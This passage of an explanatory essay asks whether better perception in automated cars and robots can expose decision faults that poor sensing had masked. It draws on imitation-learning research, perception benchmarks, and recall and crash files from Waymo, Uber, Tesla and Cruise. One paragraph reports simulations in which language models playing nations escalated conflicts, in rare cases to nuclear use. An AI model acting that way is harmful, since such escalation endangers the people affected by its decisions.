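A driver's action usually resembles the one a moment earlier, so a network can predict the driver's actions well in recordings by repeating the previous one. When the network drives by itself, the previous action is its own, and it repeats its mistakes. To find the inputs that really cause the expert's actions, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any of the 2ⁿ subsets of *n* inputs. They then tried different subsets in the task, or asked the expert about the situations where the subsets led to the most different actions.

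*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these tests used simplified environments in which the researchers had planted the misleading input. It focuses on the most common version that occurs naturally, the "copycat problem", in which a network given its recent observations repeats its last action.

Designers still avoid some accurate inputs for this reason. *CarPLAN* (2026) describes a planner that receives two seconds of history for other road users but only the present state of its own car. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) tried adding the car's current speed to their planner's inputs and found that the harm from causal confusion outweighed the benefit of the speed information. Leaving speed out also had a drawback, because the planner seemed to infer its speed from the speed limit and so planned to stop closer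 to a crossing pedestrian when the limit was higher.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites work that attributes these failures to covariate shift rather than misleading input, meaning that the network's own errors carry it into situations absent from its training data. Under that explanation, the remedy is to collect data from the situations its errors lead to, instead of removing the misleading input. The 2026 work describes all these failures as "a standing hazard", because each version has needed its own fix or expensive questioning of the expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one version works on another.

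A teacher that sees more than its student can cause a related problem. *LEAD* (2025) uses an expert program that drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, with direct access to the simulator's data. The expert reacts to vehicles that the student's sensors cannot detect, so the student learning from it sees the reaction without its cause. *LEAD* restricted the expert to what the student could see and made it drive more slowly in darkness and heavy rain. The expert's score didn't change, but the student's rose by 11 points out of 100 on a test of medium-length routes and by 1.37 points on a test of short ones.

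These cases only partly fit the idea of an accidental constraint. Driving did get worse after the planner received more information, but the network learned the misleading rule from that new input rather than already having it. An engineer who adds a sensor and retrains the planner could therefore create a fault that the old machine never had.

### Judging perception by its effect on the plan

Researchers usually score detectors on how many objects they find and how precisely they locate them. Under such scores, missing a distant parked car counts the same as missing a car braking just ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed measuring how much a detector's mistakes change the vehicle's plan, in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models using Planner-Centric Metrics*.

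They trained a network on more than 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a collection of real driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Given a map and the positions of detected objects, the network assigns a probability to each place where the car might be over the next four seconds. To test a detector, the researchers ran this planner once with the true objects *o*\* and once with the detector's output *o*. Their measure, PKL, adds up the differences between the two forecasts:

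PKL = Σ D( p(*x*ₜ | *o*\*) ‖ p(*x*ₜ | *o*) ).

Here *x*ₜ is the car's position at future time *t*, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. PKL is zero if the detector is perfect. It rose more when the researchers deleted close or fast-moving vehicles, while the standard nuScenes score barely depended on which vehicles were missing. In 75 scenes where the two measures differed on which set of errors was more dangerous, 79% of 730 answers from online workers matched PKL. Some workers' comments suggested they had misunderstood the task.

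PKL compares plans, and a changed plan may be harmless. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, looked instead at the planner's reasons for choosing one action over another. Their planner gives each action a utility, or score, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Let *a*\* be the action it would choose if it saw the scene correctly, and *a* some alternative. A perception error changes the planner's preference between them by

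Δξ = E_q[ U(*a*\*) − U(*a*) ] − E_p[ U(*a*\*) − U(*a*) ],

where p describes the true scene and q the perceived one. The score for a detector's output is the most negative Δξ over all the alternatives.

Li and Yang prove that any perception error splits into a "planning-critical" part, which shifts the planner's preference between actions, and a "planning-invariant" part, which doesn't. In one of their examples, a car two metres wide drives along the middle of a road with a traffic cone ahead. The cone stands between two and three metres to one side, but the perception system places it less than a metre from the centre line. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10 and braking hard has a utility of −5. With the correct position, driving on scores 0, which is 5 better than braking. With the mistaken position, driving on scores −10, which is 5 worse than braking, so the error shifts the preference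 by 10 and reverses the decision. If the system had instead placed the cone two to three metres away on the opposite side, the preference would not have changed.

For a car that needs about 30 metres to stop, Li and Yang's measure treats missing a stationary vehicle 30 metres ahead as worse than missing one at 20 metres, because the nearer collision would happen anyway. Over 15 rounds of training, a detector's nuScenes score tended to rise to the end, but neither Li and Yang's measure nor PKL improved significantly after the seventh round. Ten human drivers also judged 258 pairs of real scenes on which the measures disagreed. They preferred Li and Yang's ranking to PKL's 61% of the time and to the standard score's 82% of the time.

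So a detector can score higher without improving the driving. But both measures treat the planner's choice under perfect perception as correct, which is a serious limitation when dealing with masked faults. For the robot whose crossing rule ignores the second lane, PKL would count waiting at the kerb as harm caused by poor perception, and would fall to zero once an upgrade let the robot set off. Both measures would therefore treat an accidental constraint as a defect to remove. Li and Yang do warn that engineers should verify the planner before using it to judge perception, and that scores from different planners aren't comparable.

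### Small errors that cause collisions

*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) adds realistic mistakes to a planner's input, rather than removing them, to test how badly the planner reacts. A generative model takes the true contents of a scene and produces a list of objects that a particular detector might have produced, with missed objects, duplicates and false alarms. The model can generate many plausible sets of mistakes for one scene. A search program then looks for a set that makes the planner's route run into something, with a limit that keeps the search away from improbable mistakes.

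The researchers imitated three camera-based detectors and trained a separate copy of the planner on each detector's output. They used real scenes from nuScenes and counted a collision if the car's planned path over the next three seconds overlapped another object's. The table shows the share of scenes with a collision.

| Detector | Its real output | Most likely simulated errors | Worst plausible errors found |
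|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 6.28% |

The most likely simulated errors gave nearly the same collision rates as the real detectors, which suggests the simulated errors were realistic. The search then raised the collision rate by 65 to 85%. Many of the failures involved sudden braking or acceleration.

The successful attacks had errors in position, direction and speed that were similar to or smaller than those in DETR3D's real output. Two sets of detections can therefore be equally accurate by the usual measures but differ greatly in the collisions they lead to. An upgrade that reduces the average error might still introduce a few dangerous errors.

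The search deliberately picked the worst cases, so the 6% rate is not an estimate of how often they would occur on the road. EMPERROR also provides no direct support for accidental constraints, because it changed the errors but never removed them, and its table has no results for the same planners given the true positions.

### Driving with perfect perception

A perfect-perception test uses a "privileged" planner, which reads the true positions of other road users from the simulator, so camera errors can't cause its crashes. Most of these planners still have to predict what those road users will do, so the remaining failures come from prediction and decision-making combined.

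Gerstenecker and colleagues tested PlanT 2.0 in the CARLA simulator. PlanT 2.0 is a privileged planner, meaning that it receives the true state of the scene, and it learned from a rule-based expert with the same access. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes about 150 metres long that covers 44 kinds of difficult situation, PlanT 2.0 completed 83.8% of routes without a disqualifying error and the expert completed 92.27%, so the planner still failed about one route in six and the expert about one in thirteen.

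*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) reports much worse results for five other learned planners on the same routes. The best of them, PLUTO, succeeded on 35.91% of the routes, and the worst on 13.64%. Some camera-based systems did far better without access to the ground truth, including HiP-AD, which succeeded on 69.09%.

Failure rates on other tests are lower, though they measure different things. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) covers planners that learned by driving among copies of themselves. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings of real traffic, the better of these planners collided in 2.20% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for an earlier self-play system called Gigaflow. The researchers examined 56 failures and found that in 18% of them the car had driven too close to the edge of the road and hit it. *PlanRL* (2026) reports success close to 100% for a privileged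 driver on NoCrash, another CARLA test.

| Test | Planner | Failures with true positions |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive (Gerstenecker and colleagues) | Rule-based expert | 7.7% of routes |
| Bench2Drive (Gerstenecker and colleagues) | PlanT 2.0 | 16.2% of routes |
| Bench2Drive (*Bench2Drive-Plan*) | PLUTO | 64.1% of routes |
| Waymax (*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*) | Self-play planner | 2.20% of scenes end in a collision |
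| Waymax (*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*) | Gigaflow | 0.43% of scenes end in a collision |

NuPlan, another popular test built from recorded traffic, is harder to add to this table because its usual closed-loop score mixes safety with efficiency and comfort. A planner that scores 90 hasn't necessarily failed in 10% of scenes.

The failures that would remain with perfect perception range from under 1% to over 60%, so no single figure applies generally. The test matters, because Bench2Drive deliberately uses awkward situations, while most recorded traffic is uneventful. The planner matters too. When PlanT 2.0 and PLUTO drove the same routes with the true positions, one succeeded more than twice as often as the other.

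Gerstenecker and colleagues also moved objects around in PlanT 2.0's input to find out why it failed. When they placed roadworks in the opposite lane, the planner still steered around them as if they were in its own lane. It reacted to the traffic cones but ignored the warning sign in front of them, so when the researchers removed the cones, it planned to drive through.

In the most revealing test, PlanT 2.0 had to overtake an obstacle with traffic coming the other way, and it correctly waited. But when the researchers rotated the car by 10 to 15 degrees, as though it had already begun to pull out, the planned speed jumped to normal driving, even though the oncoming vehicle was in the planner's input throughout. The expert it was trained on had pulled out only when the road was clear, so the planner had learned to go when the car was turned.

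This is a real fault in a decision layer, but ordinary driving would seldom reveal it because the car is rarely at that angle with the road blocked. An upstream change could make the situation more common, though nobody has tested this. For instance, a new prediction model with unstable output might briefly predict a gap, causing the car to start the manoeuvre before the prediction is corrected.

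*Bench2Drive-Plan* comes closest to measuring how much perfect perception improves driving. Replacing the true positions given to PLUTO with features learned from cameras lowered its driving score only from 64.74 to 61.37. The score combines distance completed with penalties for errors. Giving true positions to VAD, a camera-based system, raised its score from 44.31 to 48.76. Changing how VAD represented and learned its plans, and which detections it took into account, raised its score from 44.31 to 56.38 without improving perception, a gain nearly three times as large as the one from true positions.

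Some of the remaining failures come from the input rather than from bad rules. Planners struggle to use accurate data when its form doesn't suit them. One planner scored 37.80 when it received whole lanes and 58.78 when the researchers cropped the lanes to the area near the car. "Perfect" perception may also leave things out. PlanT 2.0 repeatedly hit roadside fences while making room for oncoming vehicles because its input didn't include fences.

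A planner can also look safe because it often gets stuck. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) gave planners new destinations in recorded Waymo scenes, so that continuing as before would no longer work. A planner trained only by imitation reached 30.8% of its destinations, got stuck in 44.7% of runs, collided in 15.6% and left the road in 8.9%. Adding reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, cut the stuck rate to 1.3% and raised the share of destinations reached to 49.6%, but collisions rose to 22.3% and road departures to 26.8%. Getting stuck had therefore prevented some of the harm, although the experiment changed the planner's decision layer and not its perception.

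Outside driving, crisis simulations with language models remove perception altogether, because the models receive the facts as text. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), five models ran simulated nations. All five showed some form of escalation, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Payne (2026) had language models play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. Such games can expose bad judgement that no sensor upgrade would fix, but they can't show the effect of an upgrade, because that would require the same model to play with poor information about events and then with better information.

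### The comparison still missing

To test directly whether poor perception acts as an accidental safety constraint, researchers could train a planner with the old perception system, freeze the planner, connect the better system and count harmful actions before and after. None of the experiments above did this. Wu and colleagues retrained their detectors, and a planner trained on camera features can't use true positions until it has been trained on them too. Most privileged planners receive ground truth in both training and testing, so they have never relied on poor perception.

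Even the direct test would be hard to interpret, because planners adapt to the perception errors they train with. Suppose a detector always reports the car in front as two metres closer than it is. Human drivers in the training data stop five metres away, which the detector reports as three, so the planner learns to stop at a reported three metres. If an engineer then corrects the detector, the car will stop three metres from the one in front instead of five. Like the weapon's firing threshold, the stopping rule suited the old sensor. Retraining would fix this problem, but not a planner whose teacher had forgotten the second lane. Running the frozen planner and a retrained one with both perception systems would help to tell the two problems apart.

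The simulators add errors of their own. Zhou and colleagues replayed the recorded movements of human drivers in their simulator. The replayed car collided in 0.1% of runs when all the other cars also followed their recorded paths, and in 17.6% when a simple program drove them, because a recording can't react to traffic that has changed around it. In the programmed traffic, the imitation planner's collision rate on the original destinations was 12.2%. That is lower than the replayed human's rate, but it isn't evidence that the planner drives better. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) describes tests with each kind of traffic in both Waymax and nuPlan. Neither kind is fully realistic, since recorded cars don't react at all and programmed ones follow a simple rule.

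Training on the test town also inflates results. PlanT 2.0 scored 28.6 on CARLA's long validation routes, but 13.4 when its training data excluded the town where those routes lie.

A simulator can itself supply an accidental constraint. The first version of the CARLA leaderboard, a public ranking of driving programs, didn't penalise slow driving. The original PlanT drove unnaturally slowly, had no pedestrians in its input and ignored stop signs, yet it matched the expert's score. At such speeds, pedestrians made no difference to the result. The second version required higher speeds, at which the missing inputs mattered, so Gerstenecker and colleagues had to add pedestrians and stop signs to the planner's input.

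## Recall and crash investigations of automated cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, nearly ran this missing comparison by accident on public roads. In August 2025 it released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way, but it kept an older rule about giving way to buses. Some of its cars then began driving past school buses while children were getting on or off.

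In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to file a recall report with NHTSA, even if the remedy is only a software update. Much of what outsiders know about faults in automated cars comes from these reports and from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but can't order a recall. U.S. drivers in both directions on an undivided road generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus.

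### A rule about not holding up buses

Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how this feature could send a car past a stopped school bus:

1. The car slowed or stopped for the bus, as it should.
2. While the car was giving way, its software concluded that it might be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.
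3. To get out of the way, the car set off again, although the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The feature existed before the problem behaviour, which according to Waymo appeared only with the software release of 20 August 2025. That release changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new method, the software began to classify the car as blocking a priority vehicle during these encounters.

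Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October the company decided not to wait for its next regular release, and it installed an urgent software update on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

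Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, after all 3,067 cars it covered had received the remedy. The company knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the behaviour, dated between 25 September and 14 November, but knew of no collisions.

The hotfix changed the decision layer so that waiting for a school bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. The update also made other improvements to behaviour around school buses. Waymo does not mention restoring the old prediction method.

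Waymo points out that the pedestrian sensors kept working while a car drove past a bus. This reduces the danger, but a bus can hide a child until the last moment. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026).

### Were the new predictions better?

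According to Waymo, the answer to all three questions is yes: prediction changed, the faulty rule was already there, and the behaviour appeared only afterwards. The third answer is the least certain because it rests on the company's word. Waymo's engineers were investigating "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that some cars had passed them before, presumably for other reasons.

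NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus, halted, then drove round the front of the bus and away along its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week, so NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. Waymo told reporters at the time that neither the flashing lights nor the stop sign was visible from the car's position. If so, the Atlanta incident was at least partly an ordinary failure of perception.

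The school calendar is a weaker objection. Austin's schools open in August, so the same behaviour could have appeared under the old software during the roughly one month of term before most cars received the new release.

The upstream change was to prediction software, not a sensor. Waymo does not say whether the predictions became more accurate, but they may have. Suppose a city bus was stuck behind the waiting Waymo car, and the old method failed to recognise that the bus driver wanted to get past. A more accurate method would recognise this and trigger the rule. The old method's weakness would then have been an accidental constraint, much like the pavement robot's inability to recognise a driver who was giving way.

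But the predictions may equally have got worse. A school bus with its stop arm out is not normally about to pull away, so a prediction that it was about to do so would usually be false. In that case, the old method's correct predictions, rather than a limitation, would have kept the rule from firing and so masked the fault in Waymo's software.

The new method may also have changed what a given probability meant while hardly changing accuracy, as with the weapon's firing threshold left over from an old camera. If the new method gave every vehicle a higher probability of movement, a cut-off that suited the old method would be too low.

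The rule was wrong whichever explanation is correct, because the law requires a car to stay stopped for a school bus with its stop arm out, even if the car really is blocking another bus. A perfect-perception test could have exposed this before August. In such a test, an engineer gives the planner an accurate description of the school bus and a city bus waiting behind the car, then checks whether the car moves.

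NHTSA has asked Waymo for material that could show which explanation is correct. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025), it requests every relevant design change since March 2020. For each incident, it asks for video alongside the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. It also asks whether each modified component is interchangeable with earlier versions. If the prediction method is, Waymo could replay the recorded encounters with the old and new methods, keeping the rule unchanged, and compare each prediction with what the bus did next.

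Without that comparison, the recall is good evidence that a prediction update can activate an old faulty rule, but much weaker evidence that an improvement in prediction did so.

### Violations after the hotfix

If the priority rule had been the only cause, the violations should have stopped on 17 November. They continued.

By 24 November 2025, Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, had reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. That day, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask about a software fix and about the district's request that the cars stay off the road while children travel to and from school (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service because it considered the fix sufficient.

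Five of the Austin violations happened after Waymo sent a letter on 5 November, according to the district's account in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five are weak evidence about whether the hotfix worked, because the rollout had just begun and the cars may still have had the old software. Old software is a less likely explanation for later violations. Austin's count had reached 23 by January 2026, and the district told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall.

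NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin. On the morning of 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

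Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the worker answered and one behind the Waymo car. Nobody crashed. The mistake happened in daylight and clear weather, so neither darkness nor fog caused it.

The car was right to wait, and its logic of continuing if the bus had no active signals was also correct. It moved because it received a false answer, and with better perception it would not have needed to ask. The incident therefore doesn't fit the pattern in which an upgrade triggers an old rule. If many of the later violations happened this way, they support the engineers who want simply to improve the machines' perception.

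The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It is also investigating incidents on 14 January, which involved a bus on a special-needs route, and 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in early 2027 at the soonest.

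On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to check whether the recall had solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026), nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

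Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to its filing, but the agency is keeping the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). The query will examine what caused the later incidents and whether the remedy was adequate. It could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

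"A majority" is hard to interpret without dates. About nine weeks passed between the broad release of the faulty software and the end of the hotfix rollout. If NHTSA went on counting until November 2026, about 35 weeks of school followed the hotfix. Most incidents could then fall after it even if the weekly rate had dropped by two-thirds. But if the incidents ended in late March, only about 14 school weeks followed the hotfix, and a majority would mean that the weekly rate had dropped by little more than a third at best. (Both estimates assume a fleet of constant size and equally thorough reporting.)

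Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays. Violations can also go unrecorded or unticketed. The first known case in the recall report, for example, led to no citation.

### Other files and the three questions

Four other well-known files cover Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona; Tesla's recall over rolling stops; Cruise's accident in San Francisco; and Tesla's alleged traffic violations. The table applies the three questions to these files and to the two Waymo mechanisms.

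| File | Upstream change? | Faulty rule already there? | Harm only afterwards? | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, priority rule, 2025 | Yes, in prediction | Yes | Yes, by Waymo's account | Full, though nobody has shown that prediction improved |
| Waymo, 12 January 2026 | None reported | No fault shown | No | None |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | None reported | Yes | No | None |
| Tesla, rolling stops, 2022 | None reported | Yes, by design | No | None |
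| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | None reported | Only in combination with bad input | No | None |
| Tesla, traffic violations, from 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Undecided |

### Uber's one-second delay

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB's 2019 final report reconstructs what the software did.

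Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it repeatedly treated a person walking across the road as a stationary object or as traffic in the next lane. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings.

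The software detected 1.2 seconds before impact that Herzberg was in the car's path. It then began a one-second delay, which Uber had added before emergency action because false alarms had been making the cars brake unnecessarily. During that second, the system was supposed to check the danger, or the safety operator could take over, but the operator had been looking at her phone. When the delay ended, the software calculated that even hard braking could not prevent the collision, so by design it sounded a warning and slowed the car only gradually. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

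A rough calculation separates the effects of the late recognition and the delay. The car was about 110 metres away 5.6 seconds before impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, hard braking on a dry road, would have stopped it in about 28 metres, and the one-second delay would have added 20. The car could therefore have stopped in time, even with the delay, if its prediction had been correct at first detection. At 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres remained. Full braking would not have stopped the car in time, but it could have cut the speed at impact to about 18 mph if the brakes had acted instantly.

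Perception and prediction failed first, and the decision layer made the result worse. No upgrade preceded the crash, and poor sensing had not been protecting anyone. The crash is therefore a counterexample to any general claim that limited perception makes machines safer.

The delay does show how poor perception can shape a decision layer. Uber's engineers chose it to suit a system that raised many false alarms, and the company removed it after the crash. If they had instead reduced the false alarms and forgotten the delay, the car would still have travelled 20 metres before reacting to dangers it had recognised correctly. An engineer who improves a sensor therefore needs to look for rules that compensate for the old sensor's limits, as well as rules that those limits kept from running.

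Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter with that braking active. The car avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three. Disabling the braking resembles the missing interlocks of the Therac-25 more than a sensor upgrade. The NTSB identified the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

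### When missing something sets off the rule

Tesla's recall 22V-037, filed in January 2022, concerned a feature that worked as designed. It let cars running "Full Self-Driving" Beta, the test version of Tesla's driver-assistance system, roll at up to 5.6 mph through junctions where every approach has a stop sign. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused.

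The car rolled through the junction only if the driver had enabled the feature and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also needed enough visibility, and its software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

Tesla had introduced the feature to a small group of drivers in October 2020, more than a year before the recall. Tesla had deliberately designed it to break the law at low speed, and no upstream change had activated it. The company's remedy was to disable it.

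Poor perception would generally have made this feature more dangerous. If the cameras missed a cyclist, the software would treat the junction as clear and the car would roll through. However, a car with better cameras might also have met the visibility condition more often and rolled through more junctions. Better cameras could therefore have led to more illegal rolling stops but fewer collisions.

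A more sensible rule, to pull over after a crash, caused harm in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors then owned. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the collision for Cruise. Their January 2024 report found that the software had mistaken it for a side impact. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. Moving out of traffic is reasonable after a minor side impact but disastrous when someone is under the car.

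Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a collision. The company estimated that, before the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. No improvement in sensing had been reported, and a more accurate description of the scene would have kept the car still. The crash is a counterexample to the idea that a machine with poor perception will at least do nothing, because Cruise's car had already stopped as safely as it could when a perception error made it start again.

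### Tesla's traffic violations

NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" in October 2025, separate from its inquiry into glare and poor visibility. The new investigation covered about 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 reports of traffic violations, some of which had ended in crashes or injuries. By December, NHTSA had counted about 80 violations and sent Tesla detailed questions.

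The reports mainly describe cars that entered junctions against a red light or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. Some drivers complained that the system had not stopped at a red light, or had stopped and then set off before the light changed. Others said it had failed to detect or display the correct colour.

An automated car that runs a red light may have misread it as green, which is a perception failure, or read it correctly and driven on, which is probably a decision failure. A car that stops and then leaves on red could have made either mistake, since it may have seen a neighbouring lane's green light. Several incidents occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla took action to correct the problem. This suggests that the layout or the signals there played a part, but it doesn't show whether they affected the cars' perception or their decisions.

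Tesla's recent design makes the three questions harder to answer, because retraining a single network can change perception and decisions together. In 2024 the company released version 12 of its driving software, which it described as a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands and replaces more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. An investigator could run different versions on identical recordings to find when a violation first appeared. Showing that the rule behind the violation already existed in an earlier version would require more evidence, such as that version making the same choice when given clearer images.

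### Automated fleets and human drivers

These files describe failures, so together they can make a safe technology look dangerous. Waymo told Bloomberg Government (*Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025) that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. That is a reduction of about 92%, the figure that Kusano and other Waymo researchers published in 2025 for 56.7 million miles without a driver. Waymo later reported that, over 127 million miles up to September 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers in the same cities.

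Waymo compiles these comparisons itself, and any human benchmark requires assumptions about unreported crashes. Still, the differences are so large that only very large errors would reverse them. Tesla's published figures are less useful here because they mostly cover cars with a driver who can intervene, so they measure the driver and the software together.

A fleet can crash far less often than human drivers and still have masked faults. The school-bus violations caused no collisions, so they did not affect Waymo's crash rate. The figures also combine many versions of the software. The faulty release drove roughly 16 million miles between the first known case and the end of the hotfix rollout, about an eighth of the 127 million miles in the figures. A serious fault in one release can go unnoticed in such an average, particularly if it occurs only in a rare situation.

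Deaths are rarer still. American drivers have about 1.2 to 1.3 fatal crashes or deaths per 100 million miles, depending on the measure, so they would average only one or two over 127 million miles. A fleet's record over that distance can't show much about deaths, and it can show even less about deaths near school buses.

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, an estimated 43 million or more times in the 2022–23 school year, based on a national survey of bus drivers. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is about one illegal pass per 74,000 miles. Waymo's fleet, at two million miles a week, drove about 14 million miles in the seven weeks when it received its 12 citations, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles.

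On those numbers Waymo does about 16 times better, but they don't measure the same thing. The survey counts every pass a bus driver notices, while a citation requires evidence and a decision to issue it. If only one Waymo violation in ten led to a citation, the rate would be one violation every 120,000 miles, much closer to the human figure. City taxis may also meet school buses more or less often than the average car. The comparison makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that Waymo was no worse than human drivers even with the fault.

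The average matters for deciding whether to allow a fleet on the road. It matters less for deciding whether an update was safe, because crashes that the previous version avoided elsewhere do not protect children at an Austin bus stop. Claims Journal links to reports from October 2026 that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. At an unchanged rate per mile, that would mean about five times as many violations.

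### Why recall files cannot give a frequency

Of the six cases in the table, only the Waymo recall fits the sequence fully. These are famous cases, chosen because something had already gone wrong, so they can't show how often failures or upgrades follow the sequence.

Researchers can't calculate from recall reports alone how often upgrades expose old faults, because companies don't have to file a report for an update that causes no problems. If one change to a company's prediction software exposed a dangerous rule, the rate would be 1% if the company had made 100 changes and 20% if it had made five, but the recall report would look the same.

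The number of encounters with stopped school buses is also missing. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for each car. If the fleet had 1,000 such encounters while the faulty release was in use, 12 citations would mean a failure rate of at least 1.2%. With 100,000 encounters, that minimum would be 0.012%. Waymo's answer is not public, which is common for answers of this kind. In NHTSA's separate investigation of a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica, the published copy of Waymo's reply includes the regulator's questions, one of which asks how often each car had driven through a school zone, but the answers are blank.

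Whether anyone notices a violation also depends on where it happens. Austin's school buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, and the school district collected the evidence and wrote to the company. A city without such cameras could have the same number of violations and almost no record of them. NHTSA's original investigation began with a single media report.

Some cases never reach the files because engineers catch them in simulation, which would make the pattern look rarer than it is. Others stay out because the fault is still masked. Waymo, for example, says its priority feature was present before August 2025, but the recall covers only software from 20 August onwards, when the feature began to cause trouble. As far as Waymo knew, earlier releases did not produce the behaviour, so nobody had to report them as defective.

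Recall reports also lack a standard way to record the mechanism. Waymo explained it in the description of the defect and left the field for the cause blank. Another company could describe the same sequence as "incorrect behaviour near school buses" without mentioning that prediction had changed, so a researcher searching old recalls might miss it. A company that changes prediction and planning in one release could also mistakenly attribute a new bug to an old rule, and outsiders have no earlier version to test.

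A usable count would start from the release history instead of the recalls. For each change to sensors, perception or prediction, it would record whether the decision layer changed at the same time and what happened in the same situations before and after. NHTSA requested much of this information from Waymo for encounters with school buses. Even a complete answer would give the rate for only one company and one kind of encounter.

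## Accident inquiries after new radars at sea and in air defence

The recall files on automated cars cover less than a decade. Radar reached merchant ships, missile-warning stations and air-defence batteries much earlier, and several inquiries into the accidents that followed are complete. A person made the final decision in most of these accidents, so they show how crews as well as machines respond to a better sensor.

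### Radar and speed in fog

Before radar, a ship's officer in fog depended on lookouts and on hearing other ships' whistles. The international collision rules required him to go at a "moderate speed", which courts often took to mean that the ship could stop within half the distance her crew could see. If he heard a fog signal ahead from a ship whose position he didn't know, he had to stop his engines and then proceed with caution.

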